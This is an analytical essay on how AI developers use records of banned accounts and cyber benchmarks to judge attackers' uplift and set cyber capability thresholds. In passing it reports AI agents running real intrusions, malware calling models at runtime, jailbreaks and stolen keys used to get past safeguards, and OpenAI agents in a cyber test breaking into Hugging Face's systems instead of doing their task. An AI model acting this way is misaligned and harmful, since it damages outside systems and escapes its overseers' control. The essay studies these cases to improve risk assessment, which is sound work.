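GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025 and describes as state-sponsored. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for actors it sees misusing AI. GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and it has the highest risk score in the study, 100.

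GTG-1002's list of techniques looks unremarkable. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is more than the median of 16 techniques, but comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

The difference was that the model could carry out successive steps of the attack without a person approving each one. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, so it could run them and act on the results. It searched for exposed services, broke in through a flaw in a public web server, collected credentials, and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It adapted to infrastructure that nobody had prepared it for, then sorted and compressed tens of thousands of stolen records. People chose the overall direction and directed the final download.

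A list of techniques doesn't show how quickly the stages of an attack followed each other or who decided what to do next. One attacker might ask Claude for a script, run it, read the output, think about it overnight and come back for the next script. Another might give Claude a target in the morning and collect the data in the afternoon. If both attacks go through the same stages, both accounts get the same list. ATT&CK has no ID for an AI system that runs a whole attack. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could change, and Guru and colleagues propose new categories that would cut across the existing tactics.

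The investigators attribute the group's high score to the way it had set up its AI agents, but the published scoring criteria suggest a simpler explanation. To reach 100, an account needs full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact. A state-sponsored group with clear intent, a coding tool and real victims in several countries might get them regardless of how much of the work it did by hand. The criteria don't list autonomy. The closest one is the interface, and many ordinary accounts also earned those points by using Claude Code. The investigators may have counted autonomy as part of the model's contribution, but they don't say so in the study.

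GTG-1002's top ranking is also a weak test of the score. Anthropic had published its account of the campaign months before the study came out, so the investigators already knew how serious it was. Using the score to rank new cases before anyone knows how they end would be more informative.

An assessor can still learn a lot from the GTG-1002 case, though more from the description of the attack than from the risk score. The description shows that a model available in 2025 could carry out most stages of a real intrusion against defended networks with little supervision, which sets a lower bound on the model's capability. It doesn't show how much the group gained from using the model, because a state-sponsored group may be able to hire people who could have done the same work.

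### Does the score measure uplift?

Guru and colleagues describe the score's purpose inconsistently. In their note on the formula, they present it as a way to decide which cases deserve attention. Elsewhere, they say they developed it to assess how much AI had helped the attackers, and they treat its weak correlation with skill as evidence about uplift.

The records behind the score come much closer to what an assessor needs than an ordinary ban record does.

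| What the assessor needs | What the June study has |
|---|---|
| The actor's skill | A grade from Claude |
| The stage of the task | The ATT&CK tactics and techniques |
| The quality of the answer | Points for how far the model can enable the requested harm |
| The counterfactual | Nothing |
| Whether the actor completed the task | Investigators' judgement of actual or potential consequences |
| The share of such activity that is detected | Nothing |

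Four of the six rows have at least a partial answer. Most of that information disappears when the parts become one total.

An account to which Claude gave no uplift can get the same score as one to which it gave a great deal, as two invented examples show. In the first, a determined criminal hides his identity well and makes his intentions plain, but Claude gives him nothing useful. He gets 32 points for threat, 12 for vulnerability (mostly for the interface) and 6 for impact, for a total of 50. In the second, a curious beginner with no bad intentions gets a working exploit from Claude. He gets 3 points for threat, 32 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, which also total 50.

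Another problem is that ARiES adds points for skill. This makes sense for a security team, since a skilled attacker is more dangerous than a clumsy one, but a threshold like CB-1 is about people with only basic training. If a novice and an expert both complete the same intrusion with Claude's help, ARiES scores the expert higher, even though the novice has probably gained more, since the expert might have managed without Claude.

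The most important omission is a counterfactual baseline. The investigators consider consequences "attributable to AI's involvement", which requires some idea of what would have happened without AI, but they don't specify a comparison, such as the same attacker using a search engine, a rival's model or free hacking tools.

Guru and colleagues report that in the second half-year, more users of low and middling skill applied the model to live operations and not just to preparation. This finding would be very useful to an assessor because it is close to what a threshold for novices would cover, and it doesn't depend on a total score. But they give no figures for it. They have a skill grade and a list of techniques for every account, so they could publish the number of low-skilled accounts that used lateral movement in each half-year. The numbers would be small, with only 54 such accounts in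 the whole sample, and the skill grades are doubtful, but these counts would be more useful to an assessor than the rise from 33.5 to 56.1 percent.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) addresses uplift more directly, defining it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. It looks for this difference in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The cyber cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like.

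The clearest examples of speed come from people Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it was no longer detected. This makes it less effective for defenders to slow such a group down by learning to recognise its tools.

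A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one method with small changes. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and media organisations and the firms that served them, and breached at least 14.

Depth is the vaguest of the three measures and seems to cover how far attackers get and how much specialist work they can do. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several from across its research in its own laboratory.

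These numbers cover only attacks that used AI, so they don't show how much AI helped. AI made the three-hour attack 24 times faster if a skilled crew without it would have needed three days, but only twice as fast if the crew would have needed six hours. Anthropic's investigators say that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. They are in a good position to judge, but this is expert opinion, and they give no figures for attacks without AI.

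What attackers could have done without Claude also varies greatly. Anthropic's attribution of the Russian espionage group is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Such a group could presumably already build its own tools, so Claude may have mainly saved it time. The French activist worked alone and probably could not have run a campaign of that size without Claude. His case would matter far more for setting a threshold for novices, although the espionage group may have done more damage.

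The September cases also qualify the lesson Guru and colleagues draw from GTG-1002, that orchestration (how attackers set up the AI to run an operation) now separates dangerous attackers from the rest. Anthropic's later report treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes" because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. If that is right, adding autonomy to ATT&CK would make the records more complete but would not make them a measure of severity.

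Stolen access makes any score that treats an account as a person less reliable. The French activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on other people's API keys, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys during attacks. Such activity at first appears to the provider to come from the key's rightful owner. One attacker's work can therefore be split across several accounts, and a victim company can look like an attacker. Anthropic pieced the activity together in these cases, but a provider could hardly do that for millions of bans.

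### No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks, so even a perfect measure of uplift couldn't show that one had been crossed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds: CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that might sabotage the people who rely on them, and one for AI that could automate research and development. The Anthropic page that records changes to the policy lists no cyber threshold among the additions since 2023, and none of the five policy changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, adds one.

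Anthropic does test its models' cyber skills. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the tests run before release, reports the cyber evaluations in a separate section from those that the policy requires (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners doing defensive security work because of the cyber abilities it found, although the policy didn't require the restriction.

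Leaving cyber out is defensible because the policy covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other harms to the Usage Policy and to its research on AI's effects on society. Most of the 832 accounts surely fell far short of catastrophic harm. But a model that could attack critical infrastructure in many places at once might cause it, and OpenAI considered that possibility serious enough to set a threshold, which its model Astra has now crossed. Anthropic could add a cyber threshold without changing the structure of its policy, because its list of threats for the Risk Reports is a minimum.

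For now, Anthropic uses the findings for its safeguards. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Anthropic can make decisions about classifiers and access levels without quantifying uplift, as long as it knows which requests are dangerous and who has a good reason to make them. The June study is fairly well suited to informing those decisions.

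The blocks will also change the evidence. If they work, future bans will include more users who asked for help and got none, and investigators will have fewer model responses to use in judging what the newest models can add to an attack. Most of those responses will have gone to vetted professionals, whose ordinary work may use the same techniques as an attack, and to attackers who used stolen access or found a jailbreak.

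## Google's use of recorded attacks to choose what to test

A developer can also use misuse records to choose its tests, then use those tests to assess uplift. Google DeepMind took this approach in early 2025. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They identified seven typical kinds of attack, worked out which stages require the most resources from attackers, and selected 50 test tasks for those stages.

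Google focused on cost because defenders can't tell from a score on a hacking puzzle how attacks will change. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which keeps some attacks out of reach for groups without much money. If AI makes that stage cheap, more groups can attempt the whole attack, whereas making an already cheap stage cheaper matters much less.

### From 12,000 attempts to seven kinds of attack

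Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had catalogued the attempts. They include the use of Google's Gemini model by known "advanced persistent threats" (a label mostly for state-backed hackers) from more than 20 countries.

Rodriguez and colleagues sorted what the attackers wanted by the stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Its seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing malware or other tools), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. At the reconnaissance stage, someone wanted help understanding a public database of an organisation's staff. At the last stage, someone wanted to automate stealing data from Gmail accounts he had already broken into.

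The team then chose seven kinds of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or file
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a web form
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
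- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

It is hard to tell how much the 12,000 attempts influenced this list. The team also used a public database of major cyber incidents and data from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and doesn't report how many attempts fell under each kind of attack. The same seven kinds could have been taken from a security textbook. The records probably mattered more for the weights the team gave to individual techniques, which reflect how often each one occurs in practice.

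### Which stages cost the most

The team used Mandiant's reconstructions of real attacks to list likely bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up. To check the list, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks, from Stuxnet in 2010 to a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, and any other expenses. The team converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted any stage that made up at least 10 percent of the total cost as a bottleneck.

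| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

On these averages, an AI model that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut an attacker's total cost by 18 percent, while one that halved the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2 percent.

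The cost estimates are rough. For six of the attacks, only one expert made the initial estimates, and a second then commented on them. One case can also dominate an average. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign.

The survey explicitly estimates what the same attack would take without AI, which Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts does not. But the estimate is for a trained expert, and a novice may get stuck at a different stage. Exploitation might take the expert a few days and stop a beginner completely. The Gemini records don't show where novices get stuck either, because they describe established hacking groups.

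### Phishing, from the records to the tests

In the recorded attempts, attackers wanted more persuasive messages for business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier. Rodriguez and colleagues identified three bottlenecks for phishing: gathering information about the target, creating the harmful file or link, and delivering it. They expected AI to help by searching public information quickly and writing convincing messages tailored to each victim.

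The team then picked 50 tests for these bottlenecks from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs, an outside company, so that the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. All 50 are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model tries to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in a simulated system. Some test reconnaissance and others test malware development, which covers the first two bottlenecks reasonably well.

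The tests cover the third less well, because none of the techniques the team lists as tested involves deceiving a person. The delivery techniques it lists are technical, such as cross-site scripting and intercepting traffic. Capture-the-flag challenges are a poor way to test phishing, since success depends on fooling a person and there is no flag to find. Attackers had shown that they wanted more persuasive messages, and the team had recognised the danger, but the benchmark seems to have had no test for it.

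### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model of the time, and allowed it 30 commands per challenge. The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that wasn't working.

The model solved 40 percent of the tasks on avoiding detection, 30 percent on malware development, 11.11 percent on reconnaissance and 6.25 percent on exploiting flaws. If each task belonged to only one group, the only split that fits these percentages and the total is 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. Solving one more reconnaissance task would then have doubled that group's rate, so the differences between groups are weak evidence.

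The model did best at avoiding detection, at 40 percent, but according to Rodriguez and colleagues this skill matters mainly during installation and command and control. The surveyed experts rated those two stages the least expensive. The model's 30 percent on malware development may therefore be more worrying, because weaponisation is so expensive.

The team judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that AI at the time mostly added speed and scale. This was a judgement about uplift, which the tests didn't measure. The team had proposed a "cost differential score" to show how much a model reduces an attacker's costs, but it published solve rates and a chart of possible cost reductions instead. A model that solves 30 percent of malware tasks might save an attacker weeks or waste their time with code that fails, and it would take an uplift trial to find out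 which.

These results are now out of date. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports Google's claim that its newest model can find, confirm and repair critical flaws without human help. Google bases its claims about finding flaws on internal tests, so readers cannot compare them directly with the earlier score of 6.25 percent, or one exploitation task in 16. But a model with that score could hardly have done the work Google describes.

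### What attackers have done since

Readers can check Google's choice of attacks against its later threat reports. Phishing was a good choice. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, which covers Google's report of February 2026, the Iranian-backed group APT42 used Gemini and other models to research potential victims and write emails based on their biographies. But Google had not yet seen a "paradigm shift" in what such groups could do.

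Google's tone changed in May, when its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* adds that groups linked to China and North Korea showed significant interest in using AI to find and exploit software flaws, which fits the zero-day category.

In November 2025, Google reported its first sightings of malware that calls a language model while it runs. Two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, used models to write malicious scripts on demand or to disguise their own code. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected AI to help vary and hide malware, but they pictured it mainly as a tool for making the malware. When malware calls the model from a victim's computer, the provider may see only small coding requests from a program, so a test would need to check whether the model and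 its safeguards can detect that these requests are part of an attack.

Google (2026) also reported that private companies frequently tried to extract its models, that is, to copy the models' abilities by querying them heavily. None of the seven categories covers extraction.

The biggest change is how much of their work attackers hand over to AI. In a case from Google's September 2026 report, attackers broke into a cloud system and used AI agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of login credentials, all in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". That threshold refers to what attackers do, not to a capability threshold in Google's safety policy.

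The 2025 benchmark includes simulated networks in which the model has to combine several skills, so it covers multi-stage attacks to some extent. But 30 commands, though enough to solve a puzzle, are probably too few for a full attack campaign. Adding up the savings at each stage would also leave out what an attacker gains when no person has to carry the work from one stage to the next.

### How much the gaps matter

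Missed cases matter less for choosing what to test than for estimating how much misuse there is. If Google caught only 5 percent of phishing attempts, it would badly underestimate the amount of phishing, but it would still know that phishing deserves a test, because one well-documented case is reason enough. Missed cases affect the weights more, because a technique that investigators rarely notice will look rare. And if nobody has ever caught an attacker using a technique, the records give no reason to test for it.

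The records also lag behind the models. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their list of attacks to the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and they promise to keep updating it as attackers change their methods. But even a fully updated list would describe attackers who used earlier models, and a developer needs to know what its next model will make possible.

The records partly address this problem because they include failed attempts as well as successes. An attacker who asks for something the model can't yet do reveals what they would want from a better one, but only if they think to ask. Early chatbot users presumably didn't ask for an entire intrusion to be run, since nobody expected it to work. Experts therefore have to add attacks that no one has tried, which the 2025 method allows through its use of expert judgement.

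Newer records won't make it easier to estimate uplift. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, relays what amounts to a claim about uplift, but like the older records, these don't show what attackers would have done without AI. Comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't could once have helped a little, but John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, now assumes that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as ITPro reports. If he is right, there is no longer a group without AI for comparison, and the expert estimates of costs without AI become more valuable.

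### Google's cyber threshold in 2026

Google DeepMind (2025) linked the new tests to the company's safety policy, which recognises that AI could lower the cost of attacks. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. It has one critical capability level for cyberattacks, Cyber uplift level 1, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale. Google also sets an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach this level before the next full assessment.

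In October 2026, Google concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is approaching Cyber uplift level 1, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has reached that level. Help Net Security reports that Google announced it would release Argon first to vetted cyber defenders, who get a version without the cyber safeguards. Paying customers and the public will get access later.

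Google's stated conclusion mentions neither the 2025 tests nor observed misuse, so readers can't tell from it whether either contributed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers account enforcement and the cyber threshold assessment in separate chapters. Google's report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the sources for its scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of Google staff. It doesn't mention misuse records from Gemini among those sources.

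Under the policy, Google may use monitoring after release to analyse a model's risks, and it may update its safeguards in response. SecurityBrief US reports that Google applied what it learned from several of the September cases to its models' safety systems. For a model that has reached a threshold, Google can also consider how often people have attempted that kind of misuse and how severe the cases were. It needs stronger safeguards when there are more attempts, and may be able to justify weaker ones when there are fewer.

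That last step depends on the detection rate, which the policy doesn't require Google to estimate.

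## OpenAI's misuse reports and the risk categories of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI regularly publishes case studies of the people it bans, but much of the misuse in these reports falls outside the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 framework sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Many of the banned users were running scams or covert influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Google could turn its records of cyberattacks into tests for a cyber threshold, but OpenAI has no threshold that records of a romance scam could help test.

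### What the reports cover

Nimmo and colleagues, OpenAI's investigators, described ten cases in June 2025, including a likely task scam from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, deceptive employment schemes, and influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. Schneier's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's summary, which also lists cyber espionage.

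By October 2025, the networks Nimmo and colleagues had disrupted included some in which authoritarian governments tried to use AI to control their populations or coerce other states. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), Russian-language groups also tried to refine malware, including credential stealers and remote-access trojans, which let an attacker control a victim's computer.

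The contents page of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists three case studies on scams, four on covert influence operations, and one on "virtual targeting". Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) mentions fake legal services and a state-linked harassment effort. Judging by their titles, none of the eight cases falls in an area where the Preparedness Framework sets a capability threshold.

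| Kind of finding | Threshold it could inform | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covert influence operation | None | OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 |
| Romance scam, task scam, fake legal service | None | No category covers fraud |
| Surveillance or harassment by a government | None | No category covers repression |
| Help with a nuclear or radiological weapon | None yet | OpenAI studies this area but hasn't set a threshold |
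| Phishing, basic malware | Cybersecurity, but only weakly | OpenAI separates such "conventional cyber abuse" from the attacks in its threat model |
| Long intrusion campaign, automated search for software flaws | Cybersecurity, High or Critical | Close to the wording of the thresholds |
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | Biological and chemical, High or Critical | Close to the wording of the thresholds |

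The threshold for AI self-improvement isn't in the table because it depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, and investigating scammers can't provide evidence about that.

OpenAI bans users for misuse even when the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for the harm, and it notes in the framework that its safeguards also address many harms below the severity that the framework covers. But under the framework, OpenAI must hold back a model only for risks in the tracked areas.

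### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category, so influence operations had a threshold. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the Critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. The April 2025 version has no persuasion category, even among its "research categories", which are areas OpenAI studies because they might one day justify a threshold.

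OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion from the framework. It argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. It also wanted to limit the framework to severe harm, and thought persuasion didn't fit. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

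OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, OpenAI later reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. A value like this can guide a model's answers, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards.

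Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. thezvi accepted that persuasion partly calls for a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the company's argument, and o3 called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category.

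OpenAI's position is easier to judge against the five criteria a risk must meet to be tracked. The path to the harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, "net new" (impossible without frontier AI), and either immediate or beyond remedy.

Persuasion could plausibly meet most of these. Researchers can test whether a model changes people's minds. Writing individually to millions of voters would once have cost a campaign far too much. A false story on the eve of an election might affect the result before anyone could correct it.

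Severity is the difficult criterion. A covert campaign could contribute to a war or a financial crash, but only through the decisions of many other people, and it would be hard to show that the AI-written part made the difference. Not setting a threshold for persuasion is therefore defensible. Leaving persuasion out of the research categories is much harder to defend, because OpenAI created them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria.

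Fraud raises a similar problem. One romance scam is far from severe by OpenAI's definition, but millions of them might be. OpenAI does consider cumulative harm in cybersecurity, where the risk it attaches to the High level is a much larger volume of existing kinds of attack. OpenAI might justify the difference by saying that banks and police can respond to fraud as it grows, so the harm is neither immediate nor beyond remedy, but defenders can respond to many cyberattacks too.

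### What happens to a finding about an influence operation

For one operation in the February 2026 report, OpenAI's investigators compared comments generated with a ChatGPT account to posts on X. Help Net Security reproduces six of these posts, each from a different account, and their text matches a batch of the comments. This is better evidence than most ban records contain, because it shows that someone used the model's answers and where those answers appeared.

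OpenAI can ban the accounts, publish the case and use what it learned to catch similar operations. The Preparedness Framework also requires a review process for tracked risks, which do not include persuasion. Staff test each new model, compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards.

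To inform a persuasion threshold, investigators would need to know whether the posts changed anyone's mind and whether paid human writers would have done as well. They cannot determine either from the matching text. Without such a threshold, OpenAI also has less reason to find out.

Suppose investigators found that a campaign had used ChatGPT to change the votes of 200,000 people. The framework wouldn't require OpenAI to delay its next model, even if that model was more persuasive. But it allows OpenAI to revise the list of tracked risks when it learns "significant new information", and this finding would surely qualify. OpenAI could then restore persuasion to the list, but only after the votes had been changed.

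### The evidence that attackers gained no new capability

OpenAI's investigators, Nimmo and colleagues, concluded in October 2025 that attackers were gaining speed but no "novel offensive capability" from OpenAI's models. They described a hacker and an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, who tried to use AI to make their existing work more efficient and error-free.

Nimmo and colleagues opened their February 2026 report with the more limited observation that attackers usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. This describes how attackers work, and it would be true whether AI helped them a little or a great deal.

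Case studies are good evidence that the methods are old. An experienced investigator can read a scammer's conversations and recognise a familiar scheme. It is harder to show that the scammer gained no new ability, because this depends on what he could do before. Investigators may know that about a hacking group they have followed for years, but they will rarely know it about someone who opened an account last month.

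Attackers also split their work between different companies' models. Nimmo and colleagues describe a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but its own records wouldn't show how much the finished videos helped the operation. The conclusion is therefore more reliable for OpenAI's models than for AI in general.

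Safeguards make the comparison with thresholds harder still, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. To measure capability, OpenAI tests for thresholds with a version of the model that almost never refuses, but most of the attackers described in its misuse reports used models that could refuse their requests.

The framework treats test results as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use and misuse. If an attacker gets further with a model than the testers did, OpenAI should raise its estimate of the model's ability. It shouldn't lower the estimate just because no attacker seems to have got as far as the testers did, since attackers may have met refusals, lacked skill or escaped notice.

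### Could speed alone meet the definition of High?

Even if the investigators are right that attackers gained speed but no novel capability, a model could still reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses High for models that significantly increase existing risks and Critical for those that could create a new kind of threat. The investigators' finding is therefore evidence, if anything, against a model having reached Critical.

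A model reaches the High threshold for cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The criterion for "net new" risks also counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that AI uplift in major cyber operations often means reducing the people, time or money they require.

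Most gains in speed would still not remove the bottleneck. Suppose a hacker spends 40 hours on each break-in, including ten hours writing scripts (the numbers are invented). If AI cuts the script-writing to one hour, each break-in takes 31 hours and he can do about 29 percent more of them, but his own time still limits him. If the AI could run the whole break-in and needed only one hour of his attention, he could do 40 in the time that one used to take. That would remove the bottleneck, even if all 40 attacks used familiar techniques.

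OpenAI gives no figure for how large a gain has to be. An investigator could help by recording how many hours of human work each attack took, how many targets one person handled and which steps ran without human approval. Anthropic's reports on speed and scale contain some of these facts. A general statement that attackers "move faster" could describe either version of the hacker above.

The same problem affects biology, where a model reaches High if it enables novices to create known threats. If a novice learned to make a known pathogen, the ability would be dangerous but not novel, since experts already have it. A finding of "no novel capability" is therefore not very reassuring unless the investigators also mean that the ability was not new to the attacker.

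### What OpenAI cited for its cyber decisions

OpenAI has twice given a new model a higher cybersecurity rating than any before it. In November 2025, it judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but below High. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In September, it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid notice. It then chose a benchmark for each skill.

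The new model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications to measure consistency, the score rose from 87 to 90 percent. The clearest improvement was on Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks, where the new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one passed 8.

These results leave a lot of room for doubt. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but the two models were only three percentage points apart on the benchmark for consistency. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, that is a difference of about three successful runs. On Cyber Range, one success in 16 tries counted as a pass, which shows that a model can do a task but not that it does so reliably. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate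 set of tests by the security company Irregular.

OpenAI acknowledged that passing all three benchmarks was necessary but not sufficient for High, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

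OpenAI didn't cite misuse of its own models as a reason for the decision. The past incidents influenced what it tested, much as Google's records had influenced Google's tests, but the results came from benchmarks. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI likewise tells software developers that the stronger protections are due to "meaningful gains in model performance on cybersecurity tasks".

Investigators' records might have helped with this decision. Three months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, in which Claude carried out most stages of real intrusions. OpenAI doesn't name the incidents it analysed, so it is unclear whether GTG-1002 was one of them.

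The evidence for Astra is much stronger. OpenAI's announcement of the designation relied on benchmarks and expert-led tests and cited no misuse by customers. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

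Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another internal test, which required breaking into the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

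OpenAI also had evidence from a real attack, carried out by its own agents rather than a customer. Weeks before the designation, agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI used the incident to improve its safeguards and to design a new test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the simulations, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't use the incident to justify Astra's rating, which makes sense because Astra hadn't been involved.

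It is reasonable to decide such cases mainly by testing, because a developer that waited for a Critical cyberattack before classifying a model as Critical would act too late to prevent it. OpenAI notes in the framework that it can learn about existing risks from past deployments, but that some safeguards have to prevent harms that have never happened.

### Misuse records as evidence about safeguards

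Misuse records have a clearer role in the framework once a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI must then show that its safeguards are good enough, and the framework's examples of suitable evidence include how often jailbreaks appeared in past deployments and how quickly staff caught and stopped misuse. This evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which is separate from the report on the model's capabilities.

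With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also began sorting cyber activity to fit its threat model. An automated monitor looks for harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, and for "high-risk dual use" work, such as large-scale scanning for flaws. OpenAI uses these categories to decide which accounts people should review. It also concluded that it should judge severe cyber risk by whole campaigns rather than single actions. Records organised this way would be far more useful to an assessor than a list of accounts banned for "cyber abuse".

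A count of the monitor's hits would still be misleading. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 88.8 percent of the model's dangerous replies, but only 24.1 percent of the replies it flagged were dangerous. That share could be quite different in ordinary traffic, and OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Security professionals also do much of the work that the monitor is meant to detect, so a rise in hits might only mean that more of them had started using the model.

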